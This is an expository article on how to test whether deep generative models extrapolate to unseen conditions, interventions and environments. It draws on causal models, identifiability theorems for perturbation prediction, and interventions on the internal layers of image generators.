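# Testing whether deep generative models extrapolate to unseen environments and interventions

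## What it means for a generative model to extrapolate

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns a probability distribution from data, such as images, videos or measurements of cells, and can then draw new samples from it. Many take a condition as input, such as the first frames of a video or the name of a drug, and generate what should follow. A model extrapolates when it predicts the outcome for a condition outside the range or set of conditions in its training data. This matters wherever people hope to use a model in place of an experiment, for example to estimate what a drug would do before anyone takes it or how a movement nobody has tried would affect a robot's surroundings.

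In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on the output of a two-dimensional physics simulator. In the simplest videos, a coloured ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The model receives the first three of 32 frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generates the rest. Suppose the training videos cover speeds from 1 to 4, in the simulator's units, and a tester supplies three frames of a ball moving at 6. A model that has learned the rule of motion will keep the ball moving at 6, whereas one that has learned only what the training videos look like may produce a sharp video in which the ball slows to 4.

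Kang and colleagues found velocity errors more than ten times larger at unfamiliar speeds than at familiar ones. Recent generators still get simple mechanics wrong. In *Motion Without State* (2026), generated balls reached 49 barriers taller than their release height and crossed 43 of them, though a real ball would not have enough energy to cross any.

### What a generative model learns

Write p_data for the unknown distribution behind the training examples and p_model for the distribution that the network represents. Training adjusts the network until p_model comes close to p_data. The monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the standard measure of the mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

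D(p_data ‖ p_model) = average of [log p_data(x) − log p_model(x)], over examples x drawn from p_data

The network has no influence on p_data, so minimising D amounts to maximising the average log-probability that the model assigns to real examples. The main families of model approach this goal differently:

- Autoregressive models cut an example into a sequence and predict each element from the elements before it. Language models work this way.
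- Variational autoencoders (VAEs) pair an encoder, which compresses an example into a short code, with a decoder, which rebuilds the example. To generate, the user draws a random code and decodes it.
- Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator, which turns random noise into samples, against a second network that learns to tell those samples from real data.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise step by step. Starting from pure noise, repeated denoising yields a sample. Kang and colleagues used a diffusion model that works on video compressed by a VAE.

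Autoregressive models maximise the log-probability exactly, VAEs and diffusion models maximise a lower bound on it, and GANs reduce a different divergence, but all of these models learn from samples of p_data.

Developers usually run an in-distribution test, in which they hold back some examples at random and measure how well the model handles them. This test can expose a model that merely stores its training set. It can't show how the model handles a ball at speed 6, because the loss averages over examples drawn from p_data, and videos at that speed never occur there. Two networks could behave identically at every speed from 1 to 4 and completely differently at speed 6, yet have the same losses on both training and held-out data.

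A network's behaviour beyond its data therefore depends on its architecture and on how training happened to go. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that in networks made of piecewise linear units, no data point forces a new bend outside the training range, so the outermost linear piece continues indefinitely. Extrapolated predictions are sometimes usable. In *Pretrained Video Models as Differentiable Physics Simulators for Urban Wind Flows* (2026), a video model trained on inlet winds of up to 20 metres per second had a normalised error of 0.57 at 21 metres per second and 0.71 at 27, compared with 0.52 to 0.64 inside the range. Failure outside the training range is common but not inevitable, so it is worth measuring.

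### Mechanisms, interventions and environments

A generative model can also go wrong at values that are thoroughly familiar, because a distribution does not record what causes what. The standard tool for making causes explicit is the structural causal model, a set of equations, one per variable, that states how each variable arises from its causes and from noise. Each equation describes a mechanism, the rule by which some variables of the system produce another. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use a clinic with two equations as their example. With one of their coefficients set to 0.1, it reads:

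X = 1 if U < 0.8, otherwise 0

Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − 0.1·X, otherwise 0

Here U is the patient's age, spread evenly between 0 and 1. X is the treatment, which the physician chooses by age, and Y equals 1 if the patient recovers. In the clinic's records, no patient on treatment 0 recovered, since all of them are old (U of 0.8 or more), while 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of the patients on treatment 1 did. But if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if it gave everyone treatment 1. The worse treatment looks better in the records because age affects both the choice of treatment and recovery.

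Suppose we train a conditional generative model on those records, without the ages, and prompt it with "treatment 0". A model that fits perfectly will generate patients who never recover. This describes the records accurately but is a bad forecast of what happens when the clinic switches everybody to treatment 0. Giving a model a condition differs from changing the system, and more records from the same clinic would not correct the forecast. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) proved that for almost every system, a network of any size can match the observations exactly and still be wrong about interventions. Researchers call an effect identifiable when the training data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible answer.

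The model that forecasts best may not be the best at predicting the effects of interventions. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tested how well language models predict what happens in simulated societies. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities, but another model, Sol, was better than it at predicting the direction in which an intervention would move the outcome.

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of the system that leaves the other parts as they were; biologists who switch off a gene or add a drug call it a perturbation. Interventions differ in how much they replace. The moving ball has two equations:

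next position = position + speed × time step

next speed = speed

Setting a variable means replacing whatever normally determines it with a constant, as when the experimenter launches every ball at a speed of 6. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) calls this a hard intervention, written do(speed = 6). Shifting a variable adds an amount to its current value, so that a ball at 2 goes to 4 and a ball at 3 goes to 5. *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models* (Besserve, Sun and colleagues, 2020) restricts its theory to changes that an experimenter can undo, which allows shifts but excludes setting a variable, because setting it erases the old value. Changing a mechanism alters the rule that determines a variable. For example, if the next speed becomes 0.95 × the current speed, the ball slows down as if by friction.

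An environment is a setting in which data are collected, such as a laboratory setup, a cell line, a range of speeds, or a clinic. Each environment has its own data distribution, but different environments can share mechanisms. For example, a second clinic might give treatment 1 only to patients with U below 0.5. The recovery rate among its patients on treatment 1 would be 0.3/0.5, or 60%, instead of 37.5%, even though the two clinics have the same recovery equation and differ only in their prescribing rule.

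This example relies on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which much of the field assumes. Schölkopf and colleagues state that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. They illustrate this with weather stations. The distribution of altitudes, P(A), differs between Austria and Switzerland, but the rule that yields temperature from altitude, P(T|A), should be nearly the same. A model that stores P(A) and P(T|A) separately needs to replace only P(A) when it moves from Austria to Switzerland. A model that stores the same joint distribution as P(T) and P(A|T) has to relearn both, even though the two models fit the Austrian data equally well. In the ball example, researchers hope that training separates the rule of motion from the particular speeds in the videos.

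The principle is a claim about the world, and it can fail. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) takes up the philosopher James Woodward's caution that invariance is relative, meaning that a relation may hold under some interventions and break under others. For example, the rule that a ball keeps its speed holds for any starting speed but fails on a rough table. A tester who reports that a model has learned "the mechanism" therefore also has to name the changes under which that mechanism should hold.

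### Three kinds of causal question

The clinic example also shows how observational and interventional questions differ. An observational question is about the system as it runs, such as what fraction of the patients who received treatment 0 recovered. The answer, P(Y=1 | X=0), is zero. An interventional question is about a change to the system, such as what fraction of patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0. The answer, P(Y=1 | do(X=0)), is 40%.

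A counterfactual question concerns a case that has already turned out one way. Take a patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover. Would treatment 0 have worked? *Deep Structural Causal Shape Models* (2022) lists the three steps of the calculation, which go by the names abduction, action and prediction:

1. Use the outcome to infer the noise. Treatment 1 without recovery means that U lies between 0.3 and 0.8.
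2. Make the change: set X to 0 and leave the recovery equation alone.
3. Compute the new outcome. The patient recovers if U is below 0.4, which covers 0.1 of an interval 0.5 long, so the probability is 20%.

This answer differs from both the observational and the interventional one, and it requires the equations themselves, or assumptions strong enough to replace them.

Researchers can check an observational prediction by collecting more data from the undisturbed system. They can check an interventional prediction with a randomised trial, because random assignment breaks the link between age and treatment. Counterfactual predictions are harder to check. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) describes the obstacle as a physical constraint: a unit, such as a patient, can pass through a given mechanism at most once. After a patient takes a drug, even an antidote would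 not restore the earlier state, since the body may have developed a tolerance to the drug.

Some counterfactuals are not subject to the constraint. If a physician writes down the treatment they would have chosen and a coin then decides the actual one, the trial shows how treatment 0 works for people who would normally have received treatment 1. Raghavan and Bareinboim also describe an audit of an automated speeding-ticket system, in which the auditors recolour a blue car red in the footage but leave the driving unchanged. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives a complete account of which counterfactual probabilities can be derived from experiments. The probability that the same patient would recover under treatment 0 but not under treatment 1 cannot be derived from experiments without further assumptions.

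In a simulator, the experimenter can restore the starting state and the noise, change one thing and run the case again. With patients or cells, a tester can usually only compare a predicted distribution with the one an experiment produced.

### A ladder of tests

Tests of extrapolation differ in what the training data lack. The table lists them roughly in order of distance from the training data, with the ball as the example.

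| Test | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | The individual case | A new video at speed 2.7, after training on 1 to 4 |
| Interpolation across a gap | A value between familiar values | Speed 2.5, after training on 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4 |
| New combination | A pairing of familiar values | A large, fast ball, after training on large slow balls and small fast ones |
| Value outside the range | A more extreme value | Speed 6, after training on 1 to 4 |
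| New intervention | A kind of change | Friction, after training without any |
| New environment | The setting as a whole | Filmed balls on a table, after training on simulated ones |

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) built gap, combination and out-of-range tests from the same image collections. Their models had to recover properties such as size and colour from pictures. The rule that turns those properties into a picture stayed fixed throughout, so a model that had inverted the rule should have passed every test.

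Success on new combinations is called combinatorial generalisation, and it comes in degrees. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) distinguishes puzzles whose full set of rules is new from puzzles that combine two rules never paired in training, and both from puzzles with a rule that was absent from training. It takes some care to show that a test involves new combinations of familiar values. *AnyGoal* (2026) includes statistical checks that each factor's values occurred in training and a separate check on whether their combination did.

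The rungs are not strictly ordered by difficulty. A speed of 4.1 may well be easier than one in the middle of a wide gap. New environments also vary. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), a mirrored room rearranges familiar space, whereas a shifted layout adds space that the training data never covered. A test of a new intervention is fair only if the input contains some sign of the change. For example, the input could be three frames of a slowing ball, but not a single still frame.

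Placing a test on the ladder also requires knowing the training data, which is why Kang and colleagues trained their video generators from scratch. For a commercial generator trained on enormous amounts of video, testers have to guess what the data included. *PhysWeep* (2026) sorts physical settings into values that are common in natural video and values that are rare or absent, which is sensible but leaves some doubt about what counts as new.

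At every rung, a test needs a condition withheld from training and a ground truth, which is the actual outcome under that condition, obtained from a simulator, a device or an experiment. It also needs a way to extract a measurement from the generated sample that can be compared with the ground truth. Kang and colleagues, for example, located each ball by averaging the positions of its coloured pixels and computed its speed from the change between frames. The tester then compares the model's score with a baseline (a simple predictor that the model must beat) and a noise ceiling (the best score that measurement noise allows). Finally, the tester has to rule out other explanations of a good score, especially case-based generalisation, in which a model imitates the most similar training case instead of applying a rule.

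## Which unseen interventions the training data can settle

In the clinic example, the forecast went wrong because the records left out the patients' ages. A model can also fit perfectly and mispredict an intervention when the data leave nothing out. Take two quantities, X and Y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.8. Either of these systems could have produced them:

Model A: X = N₁, Y = 0.8·X + N₂

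Model B: Y = N₁, X = 0.8·Y + N₂

N₁ and N₂ are independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with mean 0 and variances of 1 and 0.36. In model A, the variance of Y is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1 and its correlation with X is 0.8. Model B gives the same values with X and Y swapped. Means, variances and the correlation determine a Gaussian joint distribution, so the two models generate identically distributed data and no held-out test can distinguish them.

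If an intervention sets X to 2, Y in model A keeps its equation and averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. In model B, the intervention overrides the equation for X but doesn't affect Y, so Y still averages 0. A generative model that has learned the joint distribution perfectly will produce values of Y around 1.6 when prompted with X = 2, which is right for model A but badly wrong for model B.

A single experiment would distinguish model A from model B. If we set X to 1, Y averages 0.8 under A and 0 under B. But even if we know that X causes Y and have set X to every value between −1 and 1, we can't tell whether the line continues to X = 2. A rule that follows 0.8·X up to X = 1 and then stays flat matches all of those experiments, but it gives 0.8 at X = 2 instead of 1.6.

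Training data therefore settle a test condition only relative to a set of assumptions. A condition is settled when its outcome is identifiable under those assumptions. Several groups have proved which conditions are settled under particular assumptions.

### Perturbations that add up in a latent space

A laboratory that can switch off 100 genes faces 4,950 possible pairs and will measure only some of them. Von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*, work out when the measured perturbations settle the outcome of the others. They describe each experiment by a label a, a list with one number per elementary perturbation. With three genes, (0,0,0) is the untreated control, (1,0,0) switches off gene 1, and (1,1,0) switches off genes 1 and 2 together. Measuring a cell usually destroys it, so the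 model has to predict a distribution over cells and not the change in any one cell. The assumed system is:

z = z_base + W·a

x = f(z)

Here z is a latent state, a short list of d unobserved numbers. Its unperturbed value z_base varies from cell to cell. Each perturbation has its own column in W, which is the shift it adds to z. The function f turns z into the measurements x and may be strongly nonlinear, so effects that add up in z need not add up in x.

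The theorem assumes that f is smooth, invertible and free of noise, that z_base is Gaussian, and that the modeller knows d. It also assumes that the shifts caused by the training perturbations, measured from a reference condition such as the control, span all d latent dimensions. That requires at least d conditions besides the reference.

The proof compares two models that both satisfy the assumptions and both match the training data. Some function h converts the latent states of one model into those of the other. In each model, take the log-density of z under a perturbation and subtract its log-density under the reference. Converting coordinates with h multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the factor cancels. For Gaussians of equal spread, what remains is a linear function of z whose slope is the shift. Hence h has to turn linear functions into linear functions along every direction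 in which some training perturbation shifts z. If those directions span the space, h itself is linear apart from a constant, and matching the means and variances reduces it to a rotation or reflection. The two models then differ only in how they orient the latent axes, which does not affect any prediction about x. (A similar freedom to redraw coordinates exists between the layers of a single network and complicates interventions on them.)

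If the test label's difference from the reference label is a weighted sum of the training labels' differences from it, the test shift is the same weighted sum of the training shifts. Both models must then predict the same distribution of x. Measuring the control and every single knockout therefore determines the prediction for every combination. If three genes are knocked out only in pairs, the data still determine the single knockouts, because (1,0,0) = ½[(1,1,0) + (1,0,1) − (0,1,1)]. But if gene 1 is knocked out in every experiment, including the control, the data cannot separate the effect of that knockout from the unperturbed state.

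Von Kügelgen and colleagues also show that a model can recover everything about the perturbations it has seen and still have no basis for predicting another. Let d = 2, and let the three shifts be (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Suppose a model is trained on the control and the first two perturbations. Their shifts span the latent space, so the data fix the latent state and both shifts up to rotation. But the label of the third perturbation, (0,0,1), is not a weighted sum of the first two labels, (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), so the model could assign the third perturbation any shift without changing its fit. The model can perfectly predict the first two perturbations combined, which have exactly the same effect as the third, but nothing in the training data connects that effect with the label (0,0,1).

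Prior knowledge can supply the connection. Suppose a list of numbers, drawn from the literature or another model, describes each gene, and shifts are linear in these descriptions. In the paper's example, the description of gene 3 equals that of gene 1 plus 0.2 times that of gene 2. The predicted shift is then (1, 0.2), and the condition counts as settled. If the real shift is (1, 1), the prediction is wrong even though it is unique, because the descriptions were misleading.

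### Testing the theorem in simulation

To estimate such a model from data, von Kügelgen and colleagues built the perturbation distribution autoencoder (PDAE). An encoder maps real measurements from one condition to latent states, the model adds the difference between the shifts of a target condition and the original one, and a decoder turns the result back into measurements. Training compares these simulated measurements with real ones from the target condition, for every pair of training conditions. The comparison uses the energy score, which for a predicted distribution P and a real observation x is:

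S(P, x) = ½ · average ‖X − X′‖ − average ‖X − x‖

X and X′ are independent draws from P. The first term rewards spread between the draws, which keeps the model from producing the same typical value every time. The second penalises draws far from the real observation. On average, the score is highest only when P is the true distribution.

The simulation used the three shifts above, with 16,384 training observations from the control and from each of the three single perturbations. The decoder to be learned was f(z) = e^{z₁}(cos z₂, sin z₂), so the first latent variable sets a point's distance from the origin and the second sets its angle. Since the training labels span all three perturbations, the theorem implies that the training data settle every possible test label. The researchers still split the test conditions by where the shifted latent states fall. The label (1,1,0) shifts them to a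 region that the third perturbation already covers, while (1,0,1) shifts them to (2,1), four standard deviations from the nearest training condition.

The table gives the energy distance between the predicted and true distributions, which is zero only when the two match exactly. The distances are averages over seven test conditions inside the covered region and 14 outside it, with five repetitions.

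| Method | Inside the covered region | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| PDAE | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Linear regression on the condition averages | 0.069 | 0.536 |
| CPA, an earlier perturbation autoencoder | 0.600 | 1.538 |
| Pooled data from the perturbations involved | 0.596 | 1.130 |
| Pooled data from all training conditions | 0.855 | 1.908 |

PDAE is close to perfect inside the region, but its error is many times larger outside, even though the theorem covers both groups. The theorem assumes complete knowledge of the training distributions, and a Gaussian extends over the whole latent space, while a finite sample covers only part of it. In the example at (2,1), PDAE had learned the right shift, but its decoder had never received latent states from that area and produced the wrong measurements. The authors suspect that PDAE's errors there are fairly small partly because of how neural networks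 happen to behave, and that worse cases could be constructed.

The comparison with CPA is somewhat uneven, because CPA learns to predict averages while PDAE learns whole distributions. The linear regression is a more informative baseline. It assumes that the effects of perturbations add up in the measurements themselves, which is false here because f is nonlinear. PDAE's lead over the linear regression shrank as the variance of eight added noise dimensions increased, until the two methods performed alike. They also performed about equally well on real gene data.

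### Values outside the training range

Perturbations that are either on or off raise the question of new combinations. With a dose or a force, we may want to go beyond the range. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, study an action A that changes a latent state Z, which in turn affects an outcome Y:

Z = M·A + V

Y = ℓ(Z) + U

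M is a fixed matrix, V and U are noise, and ℓ can be any smooth function. The paper proves that the average outcome at each action in the training range does not determine the average outcome beyond it. A plain network that learns to predict Y from A can use only the averages within that range.

With data on Z, the modeller can estimate the average outcome for some actions outside the training range. Suppose that M is 1, training actions run from −1 to 1, and V is Gaussian with variance 1. We want the average outcome at A = 3, where Z will mostly lie between 1 and 5. No training case has A = 3, but a case with A = 1 and V = 2 has Z = 3, so the training data include outcomes at that latent state. The modeller can learn ℓ from such cases and then average ℓ(3 + V) over the noise. This is interpolation in Z, even though A = 3 is outside the training range, and the modeller uses the linear link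 from A to Z to find the relevant values of Z.

One complication is that a hidden factor may influence both V and Y, in which case units that reached Z = 3 by chance differ from units that an action pushed there. The method corrects for this with a technique from econometrics, calculating V as Z − M·A and including it as a separate term when predicting Y. Another complication is that Z is usually observed only indirectly, through measurements such as images. The method therefore trains an encoder whose output must, on average, depend linearly on A. An invertible encoder with this property provably recovers Z up to stretching, rotating and shifting, which is enough for the forecast.

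In their simplest simulation, ℓ(Z) = −2Z + 10·sin(Z), a wavy curve that is hard to extend by eye. The plain network failed beyond the training range. Their method improved as the range widened and was almost exact when training actions ran from −1.2 to 1.2. With two, four and ten latent dimensions, they trained on actions between −1 and 1 and tested on actions between −3 and −1. Their method's errors were far below the plain network's and similar to those of a version given the true latent states.

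The guarantee requires V to have unlimited range, but a finite sample will again contain few or no extreme values. In the example above, for a unit with A = 1, we only see what happens at Z = 6 if V = 5, and fewer than one in three million units will have a V that high. The result for the encoder also requires actions that vary continuously, so it does not cover a gene that is either on or off.

### Rules for new combinations

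Additive shifts are one way to make new combinations predictable. Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues, in *Intervention Generalization*, need only a claim about which interventions interact. Take three switches, s₁, s₂ and s₃, each off (0) or on (1), and suppose the probability density of the measurements x factorises as follows:

p(x; s₁,s₂,s₃) ∝ f₁(x; s₁,s₂) · f₂(x; s₂,s₃)

The functions f₁ and f₂ are unknown. The assumption is that no factor contains both switch 1 and switch 3. Suppose a laboratory has run six of the eight settings and lacks 111 and 101. Then:

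p(x; 111) ∝ p(x; 110) · p(x; 011) / p(x; 010)

The formula works because the unwanted factors cancel. The numerator is f₁(11)·f₂(10)·f₁(01)·f₂(11) and the denominator is f₁(01)·f₂(10), so dividing leaves f₁(11)·f₂(11), the density we want. The same cancellation recovers 101 from 100, 001 and 000. If switches 1 and 3 also share a factor, the laboratory needs all seven other settings to obtain 111. If one factor contains all three switches, no such formula exists. In general, a set of linear equations determines whether products and ratios of the measured densities can yield a missing one.

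This approach works even with feedback and hidden variables, but it requires that any outcome possible in one setting also be possible in the others, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

For images, the corresponding restriction applies to the decoder. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) study decoders that produce an image as a sum of parts, each generated from its own block of latent variables. They trained on pictures of two balls at varying heights and withheld every picture in which both balls were in the upper half. Their theorem guarantees that an additive decoder that fits the training data perfectly can generate the missing pictures, provided that the training positions form one connected region and the decoder is sufficiently nonlinear. In the experiment, the additive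 decoder generated them but an ordinary decoder could not, although both reconstructed the training pictures with very small errors. On the withheld pictures, a score out of 100 for recovering the ball heights averaged 89.5 with the additive decoder and 73.7 with the ordinary one.

Lachapelle and colleagues stress that a model can separate the two balls perfectly in its latent variables throughout the training data and still draw anything in the missing corner, unless something restricts the form of its decoder. They require the picture to be a sum of parts, one per ball, which no longer holds when one ball passes in front of the other.

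Training data are sometimes enough to construct valid individual outputs but not to determine their distribution. *SEDGE* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers a request for a peacock eating ice cream when the training images show peacocks and ice-cream eaters only separately. It treats this as two requests, and features of the image determine whether it meets each one. If the two requests depend on separate features, the data settle the distribution of images that meet both. If they share a feature, such as the beak, the data generally don't settle that distribution, but it may still be possible to construct individual images that meet both requests. In that case, a tester can fairly check whether each generated image shows a peacock eating ice cream, but it would be unfair to penalise the model for how often the peacock appears in profile.

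*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts many of these results into one framework. In its models, a condition selects a setting, the setting determines a distribution over latent variables, and the latent variables generate the data. The central quantity, also used in von Kügelgen and colleagues' proof, is the log-density of the latent variables under a condition minus their log-density under a reference. If two models agree on all training conditions, some conversion maps one model's latent variables to the other's. The models agree on an unseen condition exactly when this conversion also matches their log-density differences for that condition. If the link from conditions to settings is unrestricted, a modeller can assign any setting to an unseen condition without changing the training conditions.

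The additive-shift theorem is a special case of this framework, which also allows interactions between perturbations. If the log-density is a sum of terms for single perturbations and pairs, with no terms for larger groups, then the distributions for the control, the single perturbations and the pairs determine those for all other combinations. With ten perturbations, 56 measured conditions would determine all 1,024 combinations. However, the theory applies only to densities that are positive everywhere, so it does not cover interventions that fix a latent variable at a constant, such as setting X to 2 in the opening example.

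### Sorting the test conditions in advance

A tester can use these results to find out which interventions the data can settle before training anything. Under additive shifts, the tester only has to check whether the test label minus the reference label is a weighted sum of the differences between each training label and the reference label. With a factor model, the tester solves the linear equations of Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues. Videos of the moving ball at speeds from 1 to 4 do not by themselves settle what happens at a speed of 6, but they do if we assume that the distance per frame is proportional to speed at every speed.

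When the training data settle what happens under a condition, a wrong prediction points to a fault in the model or its training, or to a false assumption. In a simulation built to satisfy the assumptions, only the model and its training can be at fault. It also helps to record whether the condition falls within the region the training data cover, because PDAE's errors outside that region came from the decoder and not from how it modeled the perturbations.

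Under the theory, a good learner will succeed on conditions that the training data settle, but a crude method may do just as well. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues tested predictions for 45 pairs of interventions on a simulated bacterial gene network, after training on a baseline and ten single interventions. An off-the-shelf regression method with no structural assumptions did surprisingly well and was nearly indistinguishable from linear regression. If the interventions' effects are nearly additive, a high score is weak evidence that a sophisticated model has learned the mechanism.

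When the training data don't settle what happens under a condition, a wrong prediction shows that the model's built-in tendencies don't suit the system, which matters to anyone who plans to use the model in such conditions. It isn't evidence of poor learning, since another model that fits the data equally well could have been right. A correct prediction must come partly from something other than the training data, such as the architecture, prior knowledge or luck. Retraining from several random starting points helps to expose luck, because lucky predictions will usually scatter. Agreement between runs is less conclusive than scatter, because networks with the same architecture may all continue a curve in the same way.

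Nobody can fully verify these assumptions on real data, which is the scheme's main weakness. A biologist does not know how many latent dimensions a cell has or whether the effects of two drugs add up in them. Some of the assumptions do have testable consequences. The laboratory with six settings can run setting 101 and compare the result with the formula. Under the latent-shift model, measuring a pair of perturbations together can reveal an interaction, because the theory recovers the shifts of measured conditions even when they don't add up. But an interaction peculiar to an unmeasured pair would go undetected, and Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues acknowledge that extending independence from the tested settings to untested ones requires a further assumption. PDAE predicted well without assuming that the latent states were Gaussian, but they were Gaussian in the simulation, so the result is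 weak evidence that the assumption is unnecessary.

This is a good reason not to treat any of the theorems as a guarantee about a real patient or cell. It is a weaker objection to using them to sort test conditions, because the tester then measures the withheld outcome, and a false assumption can show up as a prediction error. A badly trained model can also produce such errors. One way to distinguish the two causes is to train the same model on simulated data that satisfy the assumptions and have the same labels, sample sizes and noise level as the real experiment. If the model predicts the settled conditions well in the simulation but badly in the laboratory, a false assumption becomes the most likely explanation.

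## Intervening on the model's own internal variables

The tests so far give a trained model a new condition, such as a faster ball or an untried pair of gene knockouts. But many generators have no input for the change of interest. For example, a network trained on unlabelled photographs turns random numbers into faces but has no setting for the distance between the eyes. A tester can still change that distance by altering a latent variable or a hidden layer and letting the later layers finish the picture. The output should then match the effect of the same change in the world. This works only if the altered part of the network corresponds to one mechanism of the real system and the rest of the network corresponds to the other mechanisms.

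Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, looked for such parts in image generators. The hidden layers of these networks consist of channels, which are grids of numbers laid out like small pictures. They generated two faces, copied some channels from the second into the first, and ran the remaining layers to obtain a hybrid. They averaged the size of the pixel changes over many pairs to map which region of the picture each channel affects. They then grouped channels with similar maps and transplanted whole groups.

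The paper calls an intervention faithful if the altered network produces only pictures that the original network could have produced. Faithful interventions are therefore safe, but they can't extend the range of what the model generates. An unfaithful intervention may produce something new and realistic, or it may produce an artefact because a large value has saturated later units, and nothing inside the network distinguishes the two outcomes.

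### Different layers behind the same pictures

In their later work on independent mechanisms, Besserve and colleagues write a generator as two functions applied in sequence:

V = f₁(Z)

X = f₂(V)

Z is the random input, V is a hidden layer and X is the picture. In the paper's toy example, f₁ marks two points and f₂ draws an eye at each of them. Stretching the output of f₁ horizontally should move the eyes apart without widening either one.

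Training only constrains the distribution of X. If ω is any invertible function that the layers can absorb, applying its inverse after f₁ and ω before f₂ leaves the images unchanged, because the two cancel. All the pairs (f₁, f₂) that fit the data perfectly form what Besserve and colleagues call the solution set. Like the two Gaussian models with opposite causal directions, these pairs generate the same data but may respond differently when someone changes f₁ alone.

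Four coordinates are enough to show this. Let the generator multiply each random input Z by an entry of b and then by an entry of a:

True pair: a = (4,1,4,1), b = (1,1,4,4), product (4,1,16,4)

Learned pair: a = (2,1,4,2), b = (2,1,4,2), product (4,1,16,4)

The interventions must form a group, meaning the tester can chain and undo them. Here, each intervention rearranges b by multiplying the position numbers by 1, 2, 3 or 4 and taking the remainder after division by 5. Doubling turns positions 1, 2, 3, 4 into 2, 4, 1, 3, so the new b lists the old second, fourth, first and third entries. This rearrangement is a simplified version of stretching a picture, which rearranges its spatial frequencies. The true b becomes (1,4,1,4) and the product becomes (4,4,4,4), while the learned b becomes (1,2,2,4) and its product becomes (2,2,8,8). The learned model fitted the data perfectly, but its product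 after the intervention is wrong in every coordinate.

Besserve and colleagues count a learned pair as equivalent to the true one if the group of interventions leads to the same set of output distributions from both. They proved that in this model, the two pairs must then be identical, except that a constant factor may move from a to b. A tester who doesn't know the true pair can't check this directly. They therefore propose a number that requires only the learned model, the genericity ratio:

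ρ = φ(actual output) / average of φ(output) over all interventions in the group

Here φ is a numerical summary of the output, the average of the squared entries of the product. The reasoning is that if the two functions are independent mechanisms, their actual combination should not stand out from those made by rearranging one of them.

| Positions multiplied by | Product, true pair | φ | Product, learned pair | φ |
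|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | (4,1,16,4) | 72.25 | (4,1,16,4) | 72.25 |
| 2 | (4,4,4,4) | 16 | (2,2,8,8) | 34 |
| 3 | (16,1,16,1) | 128.5 | (8,2,8,2) | 34 |
| 4 | (16,4,4,1) | 72.25 | (4,4,4,4) | 16 |
| Average | | 72.25 | | 39.06 |

The ratio is 72.25/72.25 = 1 for the true pair and 72.25/39.06 = 1.85 for the learned pair. The learned pair's ratio is too high because the large entries of a coincide with the large entries of b.

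However, a ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a model is right. If we swap the true factors, so that a = (1,1,4,4) and b = (4,1,4,1), the product and the ratio stay the same, but doubling the positions now gives (1,1,16,16) instead of (4,4,4,4). The ratio can expose some bad solutions if the real mechanisms are independent in this sense, but it can't identify the correct one.

### Why training drifts towards the wrong pair

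The learned pair in the example is where stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to end up. It repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce the error on a small random sample. Consider a single coordinate in which the product a·b should match noisy observations with mean c. If e is the current error and λ is the step size, one update is:

a → a + 2λ·b·e

b → b + 2λ·a·e

This multiplies a² − b² by 1 − 4λ²e². Without noise, a and b stop changing once a·b equals c, because the error is then zero. Noise keeps the error from staying at zero, so the gap between a² and b² keeps shrinking until the factors are equal. In the first coordinate of the example, the factors drift from 4 and 1 to 2 and 2. With a step size of 0.01 and errors of size 1, each update shrinks the gap by only 0.04%, but after 10,000 updates only about 2% of it remains.

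The drift depends on the training procedure as well as the data. Besserve and colleagues found that if the algorithm updates a before calculating the update for b, the factors drift in a different direction. In both cases the training loss hardly changes, so a developer who watches only the loss would not notice the drift.

They also tried to remedy this with an extra training step that pushes the genericity ratio towards 1. In 200 simulated runs of a small image model, ordinary training eventually drove the ratio far above 1, even though the runs started near the true solution. The extra step kept the ratio close to 1 and brought the learned functions closer to the true ones. In very long runs the solutions got worse again, as one would expect if many wrong pairs also have a ratio of 1.

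### Stretching the layers of a face generator

Besserve and colleagues then tested small face generators of the kind used around 2020, a VAE and a GAN trained on photographs of celebrities. They stretched every channel of one hidden layer horizontally by a factor of 1.5, ran the later layers to produce an image, and compared that image with the original output stretched by the same factor.

After 10,000 training steps of the VAE, stretching an intermediate layer moved the eyes apart but mostly preserved the size of each eye, as in the toy example. Stretching a finer layer, closer to the finished picture, caused slight vertical artefacts. After another 40,000 steps, the artefacts were stronger and the average squared difference from the stretched picture had grown. The extra training step limited this growth. The finer layer has fewer channels, and the researchers suggest that having many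 parallel channels may protect a layer from drift.

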